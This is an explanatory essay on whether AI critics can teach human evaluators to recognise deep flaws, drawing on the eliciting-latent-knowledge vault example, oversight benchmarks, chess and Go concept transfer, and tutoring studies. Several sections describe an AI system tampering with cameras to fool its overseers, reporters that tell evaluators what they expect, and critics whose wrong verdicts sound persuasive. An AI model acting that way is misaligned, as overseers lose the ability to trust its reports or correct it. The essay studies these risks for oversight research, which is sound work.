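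*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder kind of flaw to test whether models can judge research methods. The researchers took experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one planted flaw. The change typically affected only 2% of a description of about 1,050 words. In the most common type of flaw, the experiment changes something else along with the factor it is meant to test, so nobody can tell which caused the result. Such a flaw can be deep in the same way as the mistake in the funder's report.

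For each of 1,858 experiments, models had to choose the sounder of two versions, and a choice counted only if they made it when shown the versions in both orders. The best models succeeded about 78–79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers made the test harder by removing experiments that several models found easy. Some apparent errors may reflect faults in the benchmark, because a check by human experts suggested that only about 86% of the pairs were valid. When models chose the flawed version, they often praised it for being more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to standard practice. Some models correctly described the planted flaw when they read the sound version first, but chose the flawed version when the order was reversed.

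So a critic for research proposals would raise wrong objections or miss real flaws often enough that an evaluator would need a way to check it. Its reasons for a wrong verdict could also sound like good methodological advice.

### Physicists who found their own mistakes

In more encouraging cases, experts came to accept that a model was right and they were wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, but the organisers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they checked more closely and consulted the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After these were corrected, the model's answer proved right in every such case.

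Chandra and colleagues don't describe the rechecking further, but these specialists were clearly well placed to do it. Many had made their problem by changing a calculation from one of their own recent papers, so they could rework it with code or notes they already had. For a problem about black holes, an author of the original paper needed about a day to adapt the calculation. The final answers were also numbers or sequences of numbers that were hard to guess, so a specialist was very unlikely to arrive at the model's answer by chance. If the specialist's first solution had been right, careful reworking should have given the same answer again.

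That is close to confirming a flaw, but the specialists already understood the subject, and seeing the model give a different answer was enough to make them recheck their own work. The model did not write a critique or teach them anything. A physicist from another field would have faced the same disagreement without being able to settle it. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

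A second group of physicists, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), described its checks more fully in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. The group gave apparent model errors to physicists who worked in the relevant subfield. On three benchmarks built from existing exercises and exams, they traced 148 of 152 apparent errors to faulty questions, reference solutions or grading. Some cases needed only school algebra to resolve. For example, an automatic grader had rejected P/(3√6) as the tension in a rope because the reference solution was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

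Other cases took much more work. Ansari and colleagues did not have the official solutions to CritPt, a benchmark of advanced research problems, so the physicists derived their own. Deriving a solution is a stronger check than reading the model's reasoning and being convinced by it, because a false but persuasive argument is less likely to influence the result. But it takes far more expertise than most evaluators would have, and it depends on people still being able to do the work they are judging.

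### The test nobody has run

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that research on scalable oversight has mostly tested whether judges reach the right verdict on a solution. Far fewer studies have tested whether judges who reject a flawed solution have found the actual flaw. A judge could object to a harmless step in a proof, miss the false one, and still be scored as correct for rejecting the proof.

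*FindTheFlaws* provides five collections of questions with right and wrong solutions, and notes on where each error is, what it is, or both. The collections cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. For the science collection, experts reviewed false solutions in biology, chemistry and physics and rewrote many of them to deceive even non-experts who had time to search the internet. Many of these errors should be deep for a layperson, so the collection is a good starting point for a test of explanatory critiques. Right answers can be hard to establish, however. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of the two clinicians who reviewed them gave the official answer, and the researchers marked those questions as unreliable.

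None of the experiments described here gave people a transfer test on flaws they lacked the knowledge to confirm. Such a test would first establish that the judges cannot confirm a certain kind of flaw. Some judges would then read critiques that explain the flaw, while others would read critiques that only point it out, and the test would compare how well the two groups judge new solutions without the critic.

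The second experiment in *Confirmation Bias* came closest to measuring whether evaluators learn, since its participants returned to the same four subjects over several weeks. The researchers recorded each person's own estimate before showing them the model's answer. Those estimates could show whether anyone judged later questions better than earlier ones, but the study was designed to compare two ways of checking a model's answers, not to teach anyone law, surgery or Lojban.

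## Whether a critic's knowledge can be put into terms people can learn

In the funder's case, the critic could build the missing idea out of percentages and the word "or". The first premise of the argument for teaching critics is that a critic can do the same for deep flaws in general. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for cases in which such teaching fails. They were writing for the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, and considered teaching people as a way to oversee a system that knows more than those people do.

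### A vault guarded by an AI

In their imagined case, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system includes a predictor, a trained model that takes a planned sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the forecast videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and its video would look as good as the video of a plan that stops every thief.

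The predictor has to account for camera tampering to forecast the resulting video, so in that sense its calculations contain the information that the diamond is gone. The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One is a direct translator, which works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond, and the other is a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when a plan fools people, which is when the developers need a correct answer.

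Christiano and colleagues describe both the predictor and the people as using Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. A person's network might have a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might have one for what is at each point in space. Real minds and models are messier, but the researchers want a method that works whatever the predictor's internal workings, so it has to work in this simple case too. They propose a training strategy, look for a plausible case where it fails, and reject it if they find one.

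### Teaching people what the AI knows

One training strategy has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the right answers. This rewards a reporter that sees through tricks an ordinary viewer would miss. But all these tricks use ideas that people already have. The vault's AI might corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, by exploiting transistor physics that people do not understand. A reporter that simulated the best possible human reasoning would do perfectly in training and still miss this attack.

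So the next strategy is to teach people more. AI assistants would help them with "doing science", meaning every ordinary way of improving one's picture of the world, from reading and argument to experiments. The better-informed operator could then stage attacks that use the new ideas. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and explain their results as well as they can, to see whether teaching could fail even then.

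They conclude that it could fail by requiring too much compute. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a model, makes many small adjustments that improve the model's predictions, whether or not anyone understands them. In science, people make only changes they understand. The two processes may not reach the same knowledge with the same effort. In their example, training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less compute than training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does.

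They want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the same system without safeguards, because otherwise someone may have a strong incentive to build the unprotected version. Suppose that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, that the developer will use another 10 for safety, and that the assistants would need 300 to explain everything the predictor has learned. People then learn only what the assistants can explain with 10 units, and an attack that relies on the rest of the predictor's knowledge gets past them. If the developer were willing to use 300, this particular counterexample would no longer apply.

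### Searching for a better human model

Imitative generalization is based on the idea that if gradient descent finds knowledge more efficiently than science does, people could use it to improve their own model of the world. A program learns to predict what forecasts people would make after adopting each of many possible changes to that model, and searches for the change that makes their forecasts most accurate. It also gives lower scores to changes that people find improbable.

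For the official, a change could be a short note to read before she guesses which proposals are rigorous. According to one note, novelty makes researchers careless, so only half of novel proposals are rigorous, while all the others are. According to another, novelty and rigour are unrelated, half of all proposals are novel and half are rigorous, and the funder pays for any proposal that is novel, rigorous or both. On the 300 funded projects, both notes lead to the same guesses, so the search would pick whichever she finds more plausible. If the search also covers the 100 rejected proposals, the note about carelessness fails badly, because it implies that all of them are rigorous when none of them is.

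The better note helps her because it is still about proposals, novelty and rigour. In the next counterexample, the best change to the human model might discard the concepts people care about. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and properties someone uses to describe the world. A person who adopted a model made up entirely of physical fields might predict the camera's picture very well but have no idea where in the model to look for the diamond. The model might also use the word "diamond" for something else, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

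The problem is older than the report by Christiano and colleagues. The first write-up they know of, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), considers a system that has to keep its goals when its picture of the world changes. It proposes a map that gives, for each state in the new picture, a probability for every state in the old one. For example, a certain arrangement of atoms might become a 98% chance that the diamond is on its pedestal. The map should depend on how the two pictures work, not on their labels, and ideally each picture could simulate the other. Christiano and colleagues believe this proposal also fails in the worst case, though it was never meant as a guarantee.

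They think a clean mismatch, such as a system describing the world in atoms where people describe solid objects, is unlikely and would be relatively easy to translate. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which a system relies on useful patterns that people would not recognise as concepts. They suggest that some of what goes on inside large language models may have no short explanation.

### Recognising a correct translation

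People may be able to understand a model they could never have discovered. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens handing us the program they use to simulate our universe. Finding its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but we could watch the program run and compare its inner workings with the people and objects in the video it produces. Once we had matched them correctly, our understanding might "click into place", perhaps after only a few years.

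This is a reasonable hope, since students often follow proofs they could not have found. But a few years is far too long for someone who has to judge a report this week, and a false explanation can also seem to make sense, as it probably did to Malfatti's beginner in astronomy. Christiano and colleagues aren't satisfied either. They want a procedure that lets people tell a correct translation from one that merely looks right, for any model, and they do not have one.

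### How far the argument reaches

The argument shows that nobody yet has a competitive method that guarantees people could learn whatever an AI system knows. It does not show that typical flaws depend on knowledge people can't learn, because each counterexample only has to be possible. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might yet show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They also find it plausible that AI systems mostly use familiar concepts. If they had to oversee a powerful system with little preparation, they would use AI-assisted teaching as much as they could. People can certainly learn some of what AI systems know, since chess grandmasters have picked up ideas from the program AlphaZero.

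Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, argue that shared concepts are largely the default in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word, and AI models appear to represent many human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell then prove when one agent can be certain that its concept will translate into another's. Suppose that two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and that each has a hidden variable that fully explains the connection between them. The first agent's variable, Λ, is certain to be a function of the second agent's, whatever that is, if and only if it meets two conditions:

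- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. It can be measured from either of two distant portions of the gas, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about one portion by examining the other. The second agent's variable must account for whatever the two portions have in common, so it must contain the temperature, even if the agent has no word for it. Redundancy is necessary because the second agent might use X₁ or X₂ as its variable, and Λ has to be recoverable from either.

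This guarantee is not enough for teaching. Suppose a funder either pays for any proposal that is novel or rigorous, or holds a lottery. Any large batch of funded projects is enough to tell which, because projects with neither quality appear only under the lottery. The critic's variable is the funder's rule, while the official's is whether novelty and rigour conflict in this field. If the two make the same predictions about funded projects, their variables match perfectly, with hers set to "conflict" whenever the critic's is "either quality". Her explanation is still wrong, but only the rejected proposals would show this. For many deep flaws, the evaluator and the critic make different predictions at first, so the theorem does not apply until the teaching has worked.

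Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, offer a way to identify a missing concept. When someone lacks a concept, the relationships between familiar concepts can seem contradictory. The researchers detected such contradictions in language and vision tasks by comparing human concepts with a model's internal representations, and the two agreed more closely after the missing concept was added to a simpler, interpretable model. A critic might use this method to choose what to teach, although the learner in these experiments was a model, not a person.

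### Explaining a single flaw

A critic only has to explain one flaw at a time, not teach people everything it knows, and the lesson for the official took two sentences. Christiano and colleagues give this objection some support. They concentrate on questions that people already understand, and point out that someone can learn the diamond is gone without knowing how the tampering happened. They also expect that an AI able to predict both the truth and a person's judgement could fairly easily point out where the person might be wrong.

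The objection greatly lowers the estimate of how much computation is needed. If explaining everything takes 300 units, explaining the idea behind one flaw might take a tiny fraction of one. But a short claim can need a long explanation. People understand every word of "the diamond will be gone" and still cannot tell whether it is true, because the explanation involves unfamiliar physics. An evaluator who rejects the plan without that explanation is trusting the reporter and has not confirmed the flaw. Christiano and colleagues accept this, since they are looking for an honest reporter and do not require it to explain new concepts.

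Taking one flaw at a time also works only if the knowledge can be divided into parts, as it can in the official's case. A prediction that a protein will misfold might depend on thousands of weak patterns, and then no lesson much shorter than the model would explain the prediction. The critic could state the flaw and perhaps suggest an experiment to reveal it, but could not teach anyone why the flaw was there.

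How often this happens depends partly on where the flaws come from. Accidental mistakes will often involve ideas that people can learn. But the vault's AI searches for plans that look good to people, so if they learn to catch one kind of tampering, the search will shift towards kinds they cannot catch. Bowkis and colleagues expect training to concentrate errors in much the same way. So a critic that can explain 95% of possible flaws would be extremely useful against accidental mistakes, but much less useful against a search that keeps finding the other 5%.

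*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes teaching people a model's concepts one by one, including concepts people don't yet have. The model would give examples and set quizzes, and the person would then predict how the model classifies new cases. Because the model's classifications count as the right answers, someone who had perfectly learned a critic's mistaken idea of a flaw would pass the test.

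### Whether training can produce an honest critic

Teaching also requires a critic that reports what it knows. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask whether training can guarantee this. They count an answer as honest if the system considers it the most probable one, even if it is false. By this definition, a football referee who believes a linesman's rare mistake and repeats it is being honest.

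In one of their examples, a model learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict is right, two models fit them equally well. One reports whether the code is correct, and the other, which they call an evaluation simulator, predicts what the engineer would say. The two differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove two results, using an idealised notion of a capable system as one that performs optimally under any change in its environment:

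- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every such system will be an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The impossibility in the title comes from the result about faultless feedback, which rules out certainty but does not estimate how likely failure is. The result assumes that feedback depends only on what the system does, and that training does not favour any one system over others that are equally capable on the training cases. It therefore does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings, or that favour honest systems for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, so they do not address ontology mismatch.

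The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that an honest critic would fail to teach. Such a critic could still lack words that people understand, but the theorem doesn't cover that difficulty. The theorem does matter for whether developers can get an honest critic. A critic trained on evaluators' approval might learn to report only the flaws they would accept, and so never teach them anything that surprised them. It would still have an excellent record on flaws that people can check, so such a record is weaker evidence for trusting a critic on deep ones. Better-taught evaluators could give correct feedback on more cases, but the theorem applies as long as they would still get some cases wrong.

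## Experiments in which machines taught people new knowledge

Christiano and colleagues did not settle how much of a machine's knowledge people can learn. The best evidence so far comes from chess and Go, where programs have been stronger than any person for years, and from a few trials in which machines explained simpler rules to ordinary volunteers.

### AlphaZero and four grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it may use ideas that no person has had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

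AlphaZero has a neural network that rates positions and suggests moves, and a search that plays out possible continuations. When the search settles on a line of play, it has also explored lines that it rated as worse. At each step of a good line and a worse one, the researchers recorded the network's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes for a position. They then looked for a vector v, which gives each of those numbers a weight, such that:

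v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is those at the same step of the rejected one. So v represents something that the chosen line has more of at every step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers favoured vectors with few non-zero weights and called each one a concept. Other positions where the same inequality holds are examples of the concept, and the researchers used these as the puzzles.

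Most of these vectors were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in three ways:

- **Late learning:** They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to expect about 61% of the points in a match between them.
- **Teachability:** They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
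- **Novelty:** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would pass the last two filters. People may still be unable to learn a concept that passes, because the student was an earlier version of its teacher and probably represented positions similarly. Some players may also already know the concept, since the novelty filter shows only that it is unusual in human games.

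The test on people had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Counting the repeats, each saw 36 to 48 puzzles. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or explained the moves in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

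| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

One grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreats it to the natural square. The apparently wasted move weakens the defences around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. In AlphaZero's line, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better off. The same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn had not moved. In another puzzle, a quiet queen move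 prepares the sacrifice of a pawn close to White's king, which players normally avoid for safety.

Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept is to use short-term threats to gain long-term advantages. They acknowledge that it is hard to say exactly what the two puzzles have in common, so the grandmaster may have learned something that nobody can yet describe.

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have shifted the average) of 0.12, but this seems inconsistent with their own counts, which imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three times its standard error, not seven times, so it is probably real but much less certain than the reported figure implies.

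The lack of a comparison group is a bigger weakness. The researchers checked whether random positions from AlphaZero's games would have taught a model just as well, but they did not check this with people. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a grandmaster might simply have learned to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think top players are less prone to it because they look for surprising moves anyway. The final puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers randomly assigned only 12 puzzles to each test.

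Scoring grandmasters by whether they choose AlphaZero's move is reasonable in chess, because the program is much stronger than any person. But a grandmaster could choose that move for the wrong reason.

The result is limited evidence about other people because Schut and colleagues taught only top players. They chose these players because they suspected that only experts at the edge of human knowledge could learn these concepts. This was the right choice for testing whether people can learn ideas that nobody has yet, and theirs is the only trial described here that tested it.

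### Machines that explain rules to ordinary people

Ultra-strong machine learning, which requires a machine's explanation to help people more than self-study does, has mostly involved simpler ideas and less expert learners. Ai and colleagues describe several early successes. In the first, people studied logic programs that a machine had learned. In later trials, researchers used templates written by hand to turn such programs into text and pictures. One set of explanations taught people a winning strategy for the Island Game, which is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming territories, and win by holding all three territories on one island or three with the same resource. Another set helped people rediscover merge sort, which sorts a list by merging shorter sorted lists. The learners worked with piles of fruit and a balance scale.

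The Island Game research found that people can do worse with an explanation than without one if understanding the explanation takes more mental effort than solving the problem. For example, a player who can immediately see which territory completes a set of three gains nothing from a paragraph about how to find it, and may be distracted by it.

Templates take expert effort for every new subject, so Ai and colleagues tried to automate the writing. Their task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the possible locations of the fault into two equal groups, because either result then rules out half of them. If a test puts a share p of the locations in one group, the information it gives, in bits, is:

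H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The learners' scores depended on how much information their chosen test gave compared with the best test available. With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit, while one that splits them one and seven gives about 0.54 bits.

A learning program worked out the strategy from example circuits, and language models turned its rules into plain English. Other language models graded these explanations, and the researchers read the top quarter and picked correct ones. They recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 studied by themselves, 62 received the machine's explanations and 42 received short explanations written by experts. All of them practised on examples with feedback, then answered 15 new questions, five each on circuits, blocked water pipes and searches for a number in an ordered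 list, which can all be solved with the same strategy.

The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of question. The researchers then ran an unplanned analysis of the 56 people who had done best on their first question. Among them, the expert-written explanations raised scores on circuits by 1.08 SD compared with self-study, a very large effect, while the machine's explanations made no significant difference. But 56 people in three groups is a small sample, and the comparison with self-study only just reached significance (p = 0.046), so the benefit of expert explanations needs to be confirmed in a new trial. The lack of any clear benefit from the machine's explanations is better supported, because it comes from the planned analysis of all 144 people.

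The machine's explanations were much longer than the expert's. The expert's advice on choosing a test takes 38 words. It says to compare the sizes of the two groups for each possible test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The machine's version of this rule is correct, but it takes more than 300 words, and the reader has to learn four names ("Test Point Evaluator", "Circuit Divider", "Group Size Calculator" and "Optimal Test Finder") and five steps for using them.

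The language models that graded the texts did not penalise this. They preferred the machine's explanations for the Island Game and merge sort to the templates from the earlier trials, even though those templates had helped people learn. They also gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to an explanation of the circuit task that was wrong for many circuits. Training a critic to write explanations that such models rate highly could produce longer lessons without teaching people more.

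DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the explanations, are much less capable than the models of late 2026. The newer models may explain things better, but the developer would still need to test their explanations on people to find out which ones work.

### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

The strongest evidence that people can learn a lot from a machine comes from Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Professionals can't use programs during matches, so their later games test what they can do unaided.

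*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the study compared the player's estimated chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. If the player's move gave a 49% chance and the program's gave 52%, the player had lost three percentage points. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

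Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured the change across 749,190 moves from 2015 to 2019. Players lost an average of 2.47 points per move before a program stronger than any professional became publicly available in 2017, and about 0.76 points (30%) less afterwards.

Players might have achieved this by memorising the program's moves. Shin and colleagues found three reasons to think that they did more than that:

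- About 60% of the players' moves differed from the program's choice, and these improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records, yet play also improved between moves 21 and 50.
- Players responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred moves, which a memorised sequence would not have prepared them for.

A player could pass all of these tests by learning general habits from the program without knowing why the habits work. Still, the tests measure transfer on a larger scale than any teaching experiment has.

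Go programs became available in stages, which gives some evidence about what the players learned from. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. For 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, players could study the moves in its published games, but their own play hardly improved. The free program Leela Zero came out in October 2017, and study tools based on it soon followed. These tools showed several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and how play might continue. Players could also enter their own games and see how much each mistake had lowered their chance of winning. Their play then clearly improved, mostly in the first 50 moves.

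Players in military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, during which professionals have little time or computing power to study Go. Players who were serving when the programs appeared showed no significant improvement. Once the tools were available, players with access to them reduced their average loss by 0.28 points more than those in the military. When only AlphaGo's games were available, the difference was 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Players who served before AlphaGo appeared did not fall behind like this, so military service alone probably does not explain the result.

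Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned by seeing the program's reasoning and not just its moves. "Reasoning" overstates what the tools provided, since they showed win rates and continuations but never stated why a move was good. The tools also gave players immediate feedback on their own ideas, which may have mattered just as much. Some of the later improvement could also have come from AlphaGo's games, if players needed more than a year to absorb them. The comparison with soldiers does not rule this out, because the soldiers had less time to study those games too.

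Studies disagree about which players learned most, partly because they measure different things. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* found that the quality of moves improved more among younger and less skilled professionals. Less skilled players had more mistakes to correct. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked at which standard opening patterns players used and found that the strongest players changed the most. The researchers suggest that a program that gives no explanations is most useful to people who can work out the reasons for themselves.

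They also found that players became more alike. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of the total before the programs appeared and as much as 37% afterward. This may just mean that Go players found better openings, but evaluators taught by one critic might come to share its blind spots.

### Examples, words and time

The clearest gains came from examples. The grandmasters studied lines of play, and the Go players studied moves, continuations and win rates. Well-chosen examples can convey an idea that has no name, which eases the worry behind the first premise that a critic may lack words people understand. Words also helped when they were brief and matched to the task, as in the Island Game.

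A critic could add a dozen short reports to its lesson for the official at the research funder. Some would come from funders that pay for any proposal that is novel or rigorous, and others from funders that hold a lottery. She would judge each report and then see the figures for all the proposals, including the rejected ones. She might learn to tell the two kinds of report apart even if she could not explain the difference.

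But her examples would need trustworthy answers. A Go player who doubts a program's advice can try the move in real games, and the program has a long record of winning. The official can check the figures if the funders kept their records, but for many deep flaws the critic would have to supply both the examples and the answers. None of these studies tested the fifth premise, that right and wrong explanations lead to different verdicts, because none taught people a false idea to see whether they would notice.

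The learners who clearly gained from new ideas already knew a great deal. Even the weaker Go players were full-time professionals, and in the circuit trial only people who began well seemed to benefit from the experts' explanations. The grandmasters could learn something from a dozen or so positions because they had spent years learning to read them. An official who has never thought about selection effects is more like the volunteers in the circuit trial, although the idea she needs is much simpler than AlphaZero's.

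Time may matter as much as knowledge. The Go players improved over months and years of study and regular matches, whereas the circuit volunteers spent about a minute on each question. An evaluator who judges the same kind of report every week could gain experience as the Go players did, but one who faces a different deep flaw in every report would have to start again each time.

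## What tutoring and expert explanation achieve

The Go players improved over months, using programs that never explained a move. A teacher who works with one person and responds to their mistakes might teach an idea much faster. Hopes for AI tutors often go back to a 1984 essay by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who claimed that tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and researchers use it to compare gains on different tests. A gain of 0.3 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, and a gain of two SD would move them to about the 98th.

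### Bloom's two standard deviations

Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* traces Bloom's claim to the dissertations of two of his students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Children in grades 4, 5 and 8 were randomly assigned to ordinary lessons or a tutor for three weeks. The younger children learned probability and the older ones cartography, because these subjects were new to them. The tutored children finished about two standard deviations ahead of those in ordinary lessons.

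The tutored children also received extra quizzes and corrections, though. Every child took a quiz at the end of each unit, but a tutored child who scored below 80% (90% in Burke's study) then received corrections and a second quiz with new questions. In the third week of Anania's experiment, tutored children scored 30 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first. Another group had ordinary lessons with the extra quizzes and corrections, and finished about 1.1 SD ahead of children who had only the lessons. That leaves roughly 0.9 SD of the tutored children's lead for the tutors, who had also received special training.

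Large reviews found smaller effects. According to Education Next, a 1982 review of 65 studies put the average effect of tutoring at 0.33 SD, and a 2020 review of 96 randomised studies put it at 0.37 SD. None of the 96 reached two SD. In the 1982 review, tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on narrow tests that the researchers had written, but by only 0.27 SD on broad standardised tests. Anania and Burke used narrow tests, so their 0.9 SD is about what other tutors achieved on such tests.

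Kurt VanLehn compared human and computer tutors in a 2011 review. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, human tutors raised scores by 0.79 SD compared with no tutoring. Programs that responded to each step of a student's work raised them by 0.76 SD, and programs that responded only to the final answer raised them by 0.31 SD. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), a review of 50 evaluations, found a median gain of 0.66 SD from intelligent tutoring systems. The gain again depended heavily on the kind of test.

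These programs came before language models and could offer only prewritten hints. If they nearly matched human tutors, free conversation can't account for much of what human tutors achieve, and responding to each step of a student's work seems to matter more.

### Learning from being stuck

VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003), in *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, analysed about 125 hours of conversation between expert tutors and physics students. They compared moments when students learned something with moments when they did not. Students seldom learned unless they had reached an impasse, meaning they were stuck, whatever explanation the tutor gave. When they were stuck, explanations sometimes helped, and the kind of explanation associated with learning depended on the kind of knowledge being learned. The impasses were not experimentally assigned, so they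 may partly be a sign that students were trying hard.

An experiment gives firmer evidence that tutors' explanations add little. In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues told some tutors to prompt students instead of explaining anything or giving feedback. Their students learned just as much as those who were tutored in the ordinary way. VanLehn (2007) reports that in Chi and colleagues' transcripts of ordinary tutoring, students who took more part in the conversation also did much better on the test afterwards. VanLehn also quotes a 1975 study in which the researchers called three tutors' approach "disastrous". The tutors had mostly shown children how to assemble something and then asked them to do the same.

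Students seem to learn more from explanations they work out themselves than from explanations they are given. In preliminary results from LearnLab's *Hausmann Study*, students who received explanations learned less than students who had to explain the material to themselves, and did about as well as students who received no explanation and only paraphrased the material.

A worked example in VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* suggests why this might be. It calculates the speed of a roller coaster after a frictionless drop of 200 metres, and VanLehn recommends that students explain each line. But the example mistakenly gives the energy of motion as mv² instead of ½mv², so the speed comes out at about 45 metres per second instead of 63. A student who only reads the solution will learn the wrong formula, while one who tries to justify each line may notice that the answer is wrong, but only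 if they know enough about falling objects.

VanLehn notes that reading or hearing an explanation is still quicker than working something out, and may be better when an idea is completely new. Good tutors often begin by showing how to solve a problem, then let the student try with hints, which they gradually withdraw. Novice tutors explain more than experts, who leave as much of the work as possible to the student. Chi suggests that some common moves, such as asking an opening question, giving feedback and asking whether the student understands, can teach a template for solving problems without giving deep understanding. An evaluator who had learned only a template would be unable to check a flaw when the template didn't apply.

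An explanatory critique usually begins with the answer, so the evaluator never gets stuck. A critic could instead give the official the funder's rule and tell her that half of all proposals are rigorous, whether or not they are novel. It could then ask her what share of the funded projects that aren't novel are rigorous. She would probably say half. When she sees from the records that all of them are, she has a reason to look for an explanation, and she may find it herself. This takes longer than reading two sentences, but the tutoring research suggests that she is more likely to learn from it.

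### Why experts explain badly

People who know something well find it hard to imagine not knowing it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A statistician might tell the official that the report "conditions on a collider", meaning that it looks only at cases picked out by something that novelty and rigour both affect. Another statistician would understand the phrase without further explanation, but the official would not. The statistician might not notice her confusion, because the reasoning behind the term has become automatic.

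According to VanLehn, students rarely master a concept or skill from an explanation alone, though even professors who have lectured for years may believe that a clear explanation is enough. Tutors could make up for this by finding out what a student doesn't understand. They usually know which correct ideas the student lacks, but they rarely know which mistaken ideas the student holds or ask questions that would reveal them.

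In studies that VanLehn reviews, tutors taught more effectively after researchers told them which correct ideas a student was missing. But detailed information about a student's misconceptions typically didn't change how tutors taught or how much the student learned. Tutors also weren't more effective when they worked with the same student for a long time.

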